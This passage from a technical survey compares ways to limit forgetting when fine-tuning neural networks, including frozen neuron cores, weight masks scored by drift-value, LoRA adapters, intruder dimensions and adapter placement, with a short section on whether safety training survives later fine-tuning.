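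Aguilar measured where the drift came from in a language model with a frozen core of feed-forward neurons. Attention accounted for about 49% of it and the trainable feed-forward neurons for about 27%. About 24% came from the core, because frozen neurons that received altered inputs passed altered outputs on to later ones.

### Cutting the paths into the core

In a network without a residual stream, a developer can remove the connections that cause the problem. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) tried this in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* on VGG-8, a small image classifier. They trained it first to sort photographs into 20 categories and then to recognize the digits in pictures of house numbers.

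One baseline froze all the network's main weights and trained only a new output layer and the constants that rescale and shift each neuron's signal. Accuracy on the photographs still fell to 5.4%, about what guessing would give, compared with 7.5% after full fine-tuning.

Their own method is DEFT (Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning). It starts by giving each neuron a capacity $c_i$, roughly the strength of its typical signal multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. It then compresses the network step by step, removing or merging the neurons that matter least. The cost of removing neuron $i$ is

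$$J_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons left in the layer and $E$ is their total capacity. Neurons whose cost exceeds a chosen threshold form the core, and the others are free to learn the new task. Merging near-duplicate neurons releases more of them for training.

Before training starts, DEFT applies what Mobahi and Bartlett call a structural mask. For the weight that carries a signal from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, the mask is

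$$M_{jk} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is trainable and } j \text{ is frozen} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying the weights by the mask $M$ deletes every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. A second mask, applied to the gradients, stops training from restoring those connections. Connections from frozen neurons to trainable ones stay, so the new task can still use the frozen neurons' features. Deleting connections does some damage at the start, since the frozen neurons lose some of their inputs. Mobahi and Bartlett prove a bound on this initial damage and show that training can't add to it by altering the frozen neurons' inputs.

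DEFT kept 52.1% accuracy on the photographs and reached 89.8% on the digits, compared with 94.1% on the digits for full fine-tuning. Training only a new output layer kept 63.1% on the photographs but reached just 36.1% on the digits.

These results don't separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of choosing the right neurons, so Aguilar froze the same sets of neurons with and without the cuts, in 20 versions of the experiment. One set was DEFT's choice, and one was random. A third was chosen using a new score, removal-value, which applies the cost formula above to the intact network, with capacities measured on sample data. DEFT instead records each neuron's cost when the compression removes it. The table gives percentage accuracy on the old photographs. Accuracy on the digits was between 80% and 82% in every case.

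| Rule for choosing frozen neurons | 40% frozen, paths open | 40% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths open | 70% frozen, paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| DEFT | 6.2 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 52.1 |
| Removal-value | 6.7 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 57.3 |

Freezing the most important 70% of the neurons preserved almost none of the old abilities when the paths into them were left open, and was if anything slightly worse than freezing a random 70%. Cutting the paths into a randomly chosen frozen core hardly helped either. The network kept its old abilities only when the most important neurons were frozen and the paths into them were cut.

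Aguilar also tried full fine-tuning at a learning rate 20 times lower. This kept 32.6% accuracy on the photographs, far better than any core with 40% of the neurons frozen, though well short of the two best results at 70%. A lower learning rate is a serious alternative to freezing. The runs with frozen cores all used the higher rate, so they don't show how well freezing and a lower rate would work together.

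Removal-value's lead of about five points over DEFT may not generalize. In a second experiment, with more closely related tasks, removal-value still did far better than a random choice, but its lead over DEFT was within the noise when the two were compared at equal performance on the new task.

### Choosing weights when the paths stay open

Cutting connections protects old abilities much less in a transformer, because the residual stream carries changes around the cuts. When Aguilar applied DEFT's cuts to the feed-forward layers of an image transformer, accuracy on the old task fell from 72.8% before fine-tuning to 4.4% with the cuts and 3.0% without them. Aguilar's overall policy, Guarded Freezing, therefore uses one score, removal-value, where a developer can isolate the core and another, drift-value, where the core stays exposed.

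Drift-value estimates how much a change to each weight would disturb the network. Take a single matrix, $y = Wx$. If training changes the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta_{ij}$, the output $y_i$ changes by $\delta_{ij} x_j$. When many weights change at once, the effects add up:

$$\Delta y_i = \sum_j \delta_{ij} \, x_j$$

Aguilar assumes that all the changes have the same size $\delta$ and that their signs are independent. The first assumption is roughly right for AdamW because of the way it scales each step. The second means that the cross terms average to zero when we square the sum:

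$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta y_i)^2\right] = \delta^2 \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[x_j^2\right]$$

The disturbance in $y_i$ matters only as far as later calculations pass it on. If $r_i$ is the factor by which they amplify or shrink it, the contribution of a single weight, leaving out the common factor $\delta^2$, is

$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[x_j^2\right]$$

This is the drift-value, and the policy freezes the weights with the highest values. If $r_i^2$ is 0.5, a weight whose input is typically around 3 scores about 4.5, while a weight in the same row whose input is typically around 0.1 scores about 0.005. For $W_{\text{up}}$, $r_i^2$ combines the typical squared output of the neuron's gate with the squared length of its column in $W_{\text{down}}$. For $W_{\text{down}}$, the score is the neuron's average squared activity. A forward pass over a few sample texts is enough to compute all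 of these quantities, without gradients.

The formula does not include the weight's own size, unlike pruning scores such as Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. Including it makes sense for pruning, which deletes the whole weight, but fine-tuning usually changes a weight only a little.

In the main test, Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, each in four phrasings, at a learning rate high enough to cause severe forgetting. Acquisition is the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and science, where guessing scores about 0.25. In the last six rows of the table, the runs freeze the attention weights and also apply a mask covering 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix.

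| What is frozen | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and random weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and top weights by RIA (a pruning score) | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Attention and top weights by Wanda | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention and top columns by Yamaguchi and colleagues' rule | 0.487 | 0.988 |
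| Attention and top weights by drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and top weights by Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

The Fisher score is the average squared gradient of the loss for each weight, so computing it requires a backward pass. It does better than drift-value, and drift-value does better than the column rule, but both differences are too small to count as real by Aguilar's criterion. Drift-value is clearly better than the two pruning scores and the random mask.

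Freezing attention left a loss of 0.221. The random mask recovered about a third of that, in line with the share of feed-forward weights it froze, and choosing the weights by drift-value recovered about another third. Across 15 combinations of model and training settings, choosing by drift-value instead of at random recovered an additional 20% to 46% of the loss that remained after freezing attention. Because the gain is a share of the remaining loss, selection helps most when fine-tuning does a lot of damage. The best mask in the table still left a loss of 0.066.

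Aguilar normally computed drift-value from 12 short English prompts. In a control, random tokens replaced the prompts and the resulting mask worked just as well, with retention of 0.503 compared with 0.500 for the usual version in the same set of runs. The score therefore appears to identify the weights whose movement would disturb almost anything the model does, and it can't be locating the model's knowledge of science in particular. A good freezing rule can improve retention without locating any specific ability.

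A mask computed before training can also go out of date, as circuits do. After 160 passes through the data, Qwen2.5-1.5B's retention was 0.043 higher with a fixed drift-value mask than with a fixed Fisher mask, but recomputing the Fisher mask every 20 passes eliminated this difference. In three other settings, the two fixed masks performed about equally well.

The same policy helped when DINOv3, an image transformer, learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 72.8% to 2.5% with full fine-tuning, 9.7% with attention frozen, 18.7% with an added random mask and 44.0% with an added drift-value mask. Accuracy on the shapes was between 87% and 89% in all four cases.

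Aguilar also tried two methods that add new weights and leave the original ones frozen. Image accuracy still fell to 37.3% with bottleneck adapters, which stayed active on every input. The other method widened each feed-forward layer by 10% and trained only the added neurons and the component that reads in the points. It added about as many weights as the adapters, but image accuracy was 72.5%. Both methods add to the same residual stream, so the difference presumably comes from how much the new weights add when the input is an image.

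### Does freezing help only by limiting learning?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026) offers a rival explanation, that frozen weights protect old knowledge mainly because the model learns less. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Accuracy on these old facts peaked at 93% during the first pass or two through the data, as the model picked up the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

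Freezing everything except attention prevented the fall, with the model scoring 93.1% on the old facts, but it learned only 1.0% of the new ones. When the researchers trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94.1% of the new facts and scored 78.2% on the old ones, almost the same as under full fine-tuning (94.6% and 78.0%). A model trained only on facts it already knew scored 95.8% on the old facts, so freezing the feed-forward layers had much the same effect as leaving out the new facts.

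Training only attention can suit a developer who wants to teach a model how to respond, since storing new facts matters little for that goal. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, an AI judge preferred the model's replies to a reference 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%. Training only attention raised this rate to 47.2% and left accuracy on old facts at 86.0%, compared with 79.5% under full fine-tuning.

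That explanation doesn't hold in general, though, because it doesn't fit Aguilar's results. All the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B in the table learned about 99% of the invented facts, yet their retention ranged from 0.263 to 0.511. Scores so close to the maximum may hide differences in how firmly the model learned the facts, but the VGG-8 results are less open to that objection. Accuracy on the digits was about 81% throughout, well below the maximum, but accuracy on the photographs ranged from 5% to 57%.

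*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* contains evidence that a model can learn many new facts while forgetting few old ones. The researchers used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions depart from those of an earlier snapshot. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did under ordinary fine-tuning (within 1.5 percentage points), and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

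The researchers also varied the names of the entities in the new facts. Facts about made-up entities with realistic names, such as a city called "Bergadena", caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Even a million facts about entities named with random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, so the amount learned can't be the main cause. The researchers conclude that new facts damage old ones when the model represents them in similar ways.

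### Which modules can learn without much forgetting

Models that handle both images and text provide more evidence that how much a model forgets does not depend only on how much it learns. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. They then tested it on eight general benchmarks. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over three orderings of the tasks.

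| Trainable part | Gain on each new task when trained | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder (turns images into vectors) | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention, all four matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention without $W_O$ | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward, all three matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward without $W_{\text{down}}$ | +30.5 | −2.1 |

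The last two rows make the best comparison. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$, a third of the feed-forward weights, barely reduced learning and removed most of the forgetting. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ detect patterns in the residual stream, and $W_{\text{down}}$ writes the result back into it. The researchers froze $W_{\text{down}}$ because they expected that uncontrolled changes in what it writes would bias the network's final predictions.

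They tested this idea with the counting task. During training, they asked the model to describe ordinary pictures and measured the probability it gave to number words. Training the whole feed-forward part raised that probability sharply. One resulting caption was "There are 2 photos in the photo". The model still recognised what was in the pictures but tended to turn descriptions into counts. Across training steps and methods, this bias closely tracked the loss on general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Training attention alone hardly increased this bias.

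Zhu and colleagues found that some of the performance a model lost after training on one task came back when they trained it on a different one. This would be odd if the first task had erased the underlying abilities, so part of what looks like forgetting may be a shift in the kind of answer the model gives. The researchers consider this shift the main cause, but their probe covers only counting, a task whose answers are unusually uniform.

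Results for two other models were less clear. In LLaVA-NeXT, training only attention lowered performance on the general benchmarks by 7.7 points. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ halved the forgetting but also reduced the gain on new tasks from 34.9 to 28.0 points, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. In Qwen2.5-VL, training only attention caused no loss, while training the feed-forward part with $W_{\text{down}}$ frozen lowered performance by 4.6 points.

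No single part of a transformer is the right one to freeze for every skill. Zhu and colleagues recommend training attention, while Aguilar recommends freezing it, most likely because they were teaching different things. A model barely learns new facts when only its attention weights are trained, so it would have failed Aguilar's test. Telling the time from a clock, which Zhu and colleagues taught, probably depends more on combining visual details that the model already detects.

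### Can any set of weights isolate a skill?

A theory published in November 2026 suggests that the search for a perfectly clean mask is hopeless. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, start from two common assumptions about how language models represent information. The first is that a vector $h$ in the residual stream is a weighted sum of features, such as topics or grammatical properties, each with its own direction $f_i$ and strength $a_i$. The second, called superposition, is that a model has far more features than its vectors have dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading off one feature picks up traces of others:

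$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \, (f_i \cdot f_j)$$

For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If only the third is present, with strength 1, reading the first gives 0.6 instead of 0, and this unwanted signal is called interference.

Interference does little harm during the original training, because the data is so varied that any two features rarely appear together. But narrow fine-tuning data activates the same few features repeatedly, and the theory predicts that the model will merge some of them into one direction. An old input that should activate only one of the merged features then partly activates the others, which can push the model towards the wrong next token.

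To apply this to freezing, Chen and colleagues write the change in a layer's output on an old input $h_0$ as two sums:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in \text{trainable}} \Delta W_i \, h_0 \; + \; \sum_{j \in \text{frozen}} \Delta W_j \, h_0$$

Each $W_i$ is a group of weights, such as a row of a matrix. In their account, freezing helps because it makes the second sum zero, but the first sum remains. They argue that under superposition, each group responds to a mixture of features, only some of them relevant to the new task. Adjusting a group for the task therefore changes how it responds to the other features, and no subset of the weights isolates the task from the model's general features.

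The algebra's third assumption, which the researchers call the virtual sparse weight hypothesis, is that each layer is equivalent to an idealised one in which every feature has its own row of weights. They offer it as a simplification that makes the mathematics tractable.

Superposition alone also isn't enough to support the conclusion. Having more features than dimensions guarantees that some features overlap, but not that every skill overlaps with something else. In three dimensions, one feature could have an axis to itself while a dozen others shared the remaining plane. The argument therefore depends on the further premise that real groups of weights always mix the features of a skill with general ones. That is plausible, and much interpretability research supports it, but it is an empirical claim. The argument also doesn't establish how large the side effects must be.

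In at least two cases they were small. Wang, Ping and colleagues, in *LoKI*, scored each row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by its contribution to a model's answers on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They then trained only the lowest-scoring rows, the same number in each layer. Each row writes one entry of the residual stream, so this limits the changes to entries that the old abilities seem to use least.

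They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way to call software functions. With 30% of the rows trainable, or about 7% of the whole model, it did about as well on function calling as a version the dataset's creators had trained with LoRA. Its scores on six unrelated benchmarks fell by an average of 1.2%. They also trained a much smaller model, with half a billion weights, to rank search results. An existing fully fine-tuned version had lost 84% of its performance on the same six benchmarks. The version with 30% of the rows trainable lost 0.5% and ranked results slightly better.

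The method depended on spreading the trainable rows evenly over the layers. With 10% of the rows trainable and spread this way, the smaller model lost 8.9% on the general benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues instead took the lowest-scoring 10% from anywhere in the network, which concentrated them in a few layers, it lost 30.5%. Taking the highest-scoring 10% led to a loss of 39.0%, not much worse, so it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from the scores and how much from the even spread.

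The theory rules out zero interference but allows a small amount, so an average loss of about 1% is consistent with it. An average over six benchmarks could also hide a larger loss in a narrow ability closely related to the new skill.

### Safety training as an old ability

Developers particularly want a model's ability to refuse harmful requests to survive later fine-tuning. If safety training had changed the model's weights only along certain directions, a developer could keep later updates away from those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

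Researchers subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. That part improved maths more than an equally large part chosen at random. It also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Any update along these directions seems to have a strong effect, whatever the model is being trained to do.

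In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues used fine-tuning data that was 20% harmful and 80% maths. They removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions, hoping to block the harmful lessons and keep the useful ones, but harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones and did more damage to maths. They also compared the updates directly and found that, in the models with ordinary alignment training, the harmful update had more in common with the maths update than with the alignment training it was undoing.

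These experiments concern directions that combine many weights, so they are only indirect evidence about freezing individual weights. Freezing safety-related weights has not reliably preserved refusal through later fine-tuning.

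## LoRA adapters beside a frozen model

Instead of training some of the existing weights, a developer can train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which turns a frozen matrix $W_0$ into

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA trains an $m$ by $r$ matrix $B$ and an $r$ by $n$ matrix $A$. The adapter's rank, $r$, is usually between 8 and 64. Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which the examples here leave out. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

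For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ each contain $4096 \times 8 = 32{,}768$ numbers, or 65,536 together. Full fine-tuning would train all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, 256 times as many.

A two-dimensional example shows what an adapter does to different inputs. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which passes every input through unchanged, and add an adapter of rank 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

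The input $(0, 1)$ still gives $(0, 1)$, but $(1, 0)$ now gives $(1, 1)$, and $(1, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)$. $A$ measures how much of the input lies along $(1, 0)$, and $B$ sets what the adapter adds in response. The adapter leaves the output unchanged only for inputs at right angles to every row of $A$.

With a rank of 8 and inputs of 4,096 numbers, the inputs orthogonal to the rows of $A$ fill 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. The adapter leaves the output for an old input unchanged only if that input's component in the other eight dimensions is exactly zero. Old inputs are likely to have a nonzero component there, because gradient steps build up the rows of $A$ from the training inputs, and text for a new task shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with older text.

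*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) gives the same expression, $BAx$ times a scaling constant, for how a new adapter changes the output for an old input $x$. Adapters in earlier layers can also change $x$, which is the drift that affects any exposed core.

### Adapters and masks compared

| | LoRA adapter | Training some existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | Detach the adapter | Restore saved base values |
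| Limit on capacity | Rank of the change to each matrix | Number and position of trainable entries |
| Where the change acts | Potentially every entry of the matrix | Only the chosen entries |
| Old inputs certain to be spared | Those orthogonal to $A$ | Those with zeros in the changed columns |
| Merging | Possible, but makes removal harder | Nothing to merge |

The two methods restrict training differently. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A mask that frees only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal of the large matrix allows a change of rank 4,096. A rank-8 adapter cannot produce a change of that rank, although it has 16 times as many trained numbers. But the adapter can alter all 16.8 million entries of the combined matrix in a coordinated pattern.

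LoRA keeps the trained weights in a separate file but does not confine their effect to a particular part of the network. Knowing that a developer trained a skill with LoRA therefore gives little information about which neurons the skill uses.

### Detaching and merging

Detaching an unmerged adapter restores the base model exactly, because training never changed $W_0$. But freezing $W_0$ does not guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities while the adapter is attached.

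In one of Aguilar's runs, Qwen3-1.7B with a LoRA adapter trained at a high learning rate learned only 16% of the invented facts, and its retention score fell from 0.577 to 0.241, about what guessing would give. Detaching the adapter would restore the score to 0.577. At a learning rate five times lower, the model learned 99% of the facts and kept a retention score of 0.513.

Smaller losses are common. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model with a plain LoRA adapter had lost about 5.5 percentage points on older tasks by the time its performance on a set of maths problems peaked.

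Merging means computing $W_0 + BA$ once and storing the result as an ordinary matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the base model and, apart from rounding, behaves as it did with the adapter attached. Removing the adapter then requires a saved copy of the base weights, or of the adapter so that the developer can subtract it. Someone with only the merged file cannot tell which part of each weight came from the adapter.

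Subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the base weights exactly. Suppose a base weight is 0.00001 and the adapter adds 0.001. The sum is 0.00101, but the nearest value BF16 can store is about 0.001007. Subtracting 0.001 then leaves 0.000007, about 30% below the original weight. A developer who may need to undo a merge should keep a copy of the base weights.

### Learning less and forgetting less

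Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, and later work usually starts from this comparison. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, and measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA model, with a rank of 256, solved 22.4%. LoRA did better on the old tests, scoring 61.7% to full fine-tuning's 54.5%. When the training data were programming questions with answers, a rank of 256 was enough for LoRA to match full fine-tuning on new problems, and it still forgot less.

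The maths results fit the title less well. After training on mathematical web pages, LoRA's best score on word problems was 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning, but both methods caused almost equally little forgetting. For training on maths questions with answers, the researchers thought full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

In the long training on code, capturing 90% of the variation in a typical weight change from full fine-tuning took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA adapters usually have. This may explain why LoRA learned less, but a low-rank solution could still exist, because full fine-tuning wasn't restricted to low-rank changes.

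*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, sets out when LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning. The researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions or worked reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches, which average the gradient over many examples before each step, and a higher rank didn't help.

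Reinforcement learning needed far less capacity, and even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each reward carries about one bit of information, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B contain 3 million numbers. All these experiments measured how well models learned the new material, but not what they forgot.

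Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenge the idea that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for a given amount of learning. Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the learning rate that worked best for the new task. Liu and colleagues reproduced their result that way, but when they also included lower rates and checkpoints from the middle of training, they found that every LoRA version of GPT-2 had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This finding depended on fine-tuning with the same optimiser that had trained the base model.

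The same held for Llama-2-7B, but the researchers trained it only on maths questions with answers, and the 2024 study's results on that kind of data had also favoured full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore still have an advantage on code in larger models. Even so, a low learning rate is a serious alternative to LoRA, as it was to frozen cores in the small image classifier.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six adapter methods on maths, code and image generation, with separately tuned learning rates and three runs each. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. A variant called DoRA usually scored higher on the new task but allowed somewhat more forgetting.

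There is still no agreed theory of how LoRA affects the abilities a model already had. In November 2026, *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* described the mechanism behind LoRA's resistance to forgetting as poorly understood.

### Intruder dimensions

One explanation of what goes wrong when LoRA does forget comes from taking the tuned matrices apart. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

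$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to inputs along the direction $v_i$ and produces output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Researchers can compare the strongest pieces before and after fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the existing pieces, whereas LoRA adds strong new ones. They call an output direction $y_j$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the base matrix's output directions:

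$$\max_i \, \cos(y_j, u_i) < \epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researchers varied. In two dimensions, every direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes. With 4,096 axes, the largest cosine can be as low as 1/64, so a new direction can be nearly perpendicular to every old one.

Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among the ten strongest pieces of each matrix, while LoRA models had many. When the researchers varied the learning rate for RoBERTa, versions with more intruders forgot more (rank correlation 0.97) but were no better at the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

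A correlation like this could arise because a high learning rate causes both intruders and forgetting. So Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders directly after training. In each matrix they multiplied the strongest intruder by a factor $\lambda$ and left everything else alone:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + BA + (\lambda - 1)\, \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In a LLaMA-2-7B model trained on maths with rank 256, weakening the intruders by setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. Weakening pieces of similar strength from the base model, as a control, also increased forgetting.

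This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting. It also shows that much of an adapter's side effect can be separate from its useful effect, so a developer may be able to reduce the damage after training. That is encouraging for claim 3 (that old abilities are unchanged while the trained weights are active), but in the maths example two-thirds of the forgetting remained.

*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) calculates how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its predictions were within a factor of two for 82% of layers. For updates of equal size, layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update in each layer reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without harming performance on the new task.

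Li and colleagues found that resetting the changes to a matrix's strongest original components reduced forgetting more than resetting the changes to its middling or weakest ones. This held for all six of their adapter methods.

Intruder dimensions become a larger problem when a developer merges one adapter after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders, and LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones, especially at low rank. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate.

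*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite ordering for BERT, a similar model. Forgetting over a series of tasks was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But final average accuracy across all tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so the LoRA models had less to forget. The two studies also used different tasks and training settings, and neither result seems safe to generalise to all sequences of tasks.

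### Adapters against frozen weights

Few experiments compare LoRA with a carefully chosen mask. Aguilar compared it with Guarded Freezing, which in transformers freezes attention and the feed-forward weights with the highest drift-value (the estimated disturbance from changing them). In the three comparisons below, the model learned at least 97% of the invented facts with either method.

| Model | Numerical format | LoRA retention | Freezing retention | Freezing minus LoRA |
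|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32-bit for both | 0.384 | 0.448 | +0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary BF16 for both | 0.572 | 0.625 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary BF16 for LoRA, BF16 with random rounding for freezing | 0.572 | 0.524 | −0.047 |

The last two rows contain the same LoRA result, so the sign changes only because the freezing runs differ. Random rounding sometimes rounds a small update up, so small updates take effect on average. Ordinary BF16 discards them, which in effect freezes additional weights. With attention frozen and no further mask, retention was 0.504 in ordinary BF16 but 0.338 with random rounding. The LoRA adapter used 32-bit numbers, so its small updates survived.

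Part of the lead in the second row may therefore come from rounding. Rounding can't explain the first row, where both methods used 32-bit numbers. In that setting, LoRA at a lower learning rate retained 0.444, almost as much as freezing, but learned only about 70% of the facts.

The choice of mask also mattered. In ordinary BF16 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing attention and a random set of feed-forward weights gave a retention score of 0.560, slightly below LoRA's. A well-chosen mask can preserve old abilities better than an adapter, but two matched settings, both using small models trained on invented facts, are not enough to show that it usually does.

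### Where to place an adapter

The original LoRA method put adapters only on attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that adapters learned less well there than on the feed-forward matrices, and that adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no benefit. The number of trained weights did not explain the difference, since in Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although both had about 250 million weights.

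The proposed explanation is that early fine-tuning depends on how strongly the gradients from different examples overlap. This overlap is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the largest matrices contribute most. In these models, those matrices are in the feed-forward layers. Adapters placed there should therefore make training resemble full fine-tuning.

The best adapter placement for learning a new task may not be the best for retaining old skills, though *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) found one that did well at both in hybrid models. These models combine attention with a recurrent mechanism that carries information along the text. Adapters on attention caused the least forgetting and matched or beat the accuracy of other placements, with only a fifth to a tenth as many trained weights. Adapting the recurrent part harmed performance on the new task in a Qwen model but not in a Falcon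 one, so the effect of placement also depends on the architecture.

Adapting more matrices can also increase forgetting. *GAIN* (2026) trained a model on eight kinds of text in turn. Forgetting was 11.7% with rank-8 adapters on the attention output matrix $W_O$ alone, and 21.6% with adapters on all four attention matrices. Changing the rank on $W_O$ from 1 to 16 made little difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether higher-rank adapters cause more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues generally found that they do, and *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that forgetting keeps rising with rank after useful learning has levelled off. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly constant forgetting from rank 1 to rank 32 when tasks use almost unrelated directions. The gradients in its experiments had an effective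 rank of about 1 whatever the nominal rank, and extra rank presumably does little harm if training doesn't use it.

A more radical proposal is to train one adapter on a single matrix. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, estimated how much gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training:

$$\text{score} \propto \frac{1}{d_{\text{in}}} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G \rVert^2\right]$$

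Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss for the whole matrix on one example, and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the matrix's input. In one dataset, the feed-forward matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ in layer 6 accounted for 15–18% of the total across 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B the peak was in layer 1.

Training one adapter at that spot used 0.7% as many weights as ordinary LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average score after general instruction training from 58.2 to 61.8. But the main experiments used one learning rate for both methods, so ordinary LoRA might have done better with a different one. This weakness is common, as only seven of the 64 papers on adapter methods that Li and colleagues reviewed clearly documented choosing among at least three learning rates for each method on separate validation data.

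The best place for the adapter was the same for instructions, conversation, maths and code, and it could be identified before fine-tuning. It is therefore a property of the base model, not the location of any one skill. A developer who trained several skills there would put them all in the same matrix. The earlier experiments on image-and-text models also give a reason for caution, because freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ prevented most of the forgetting in those models.

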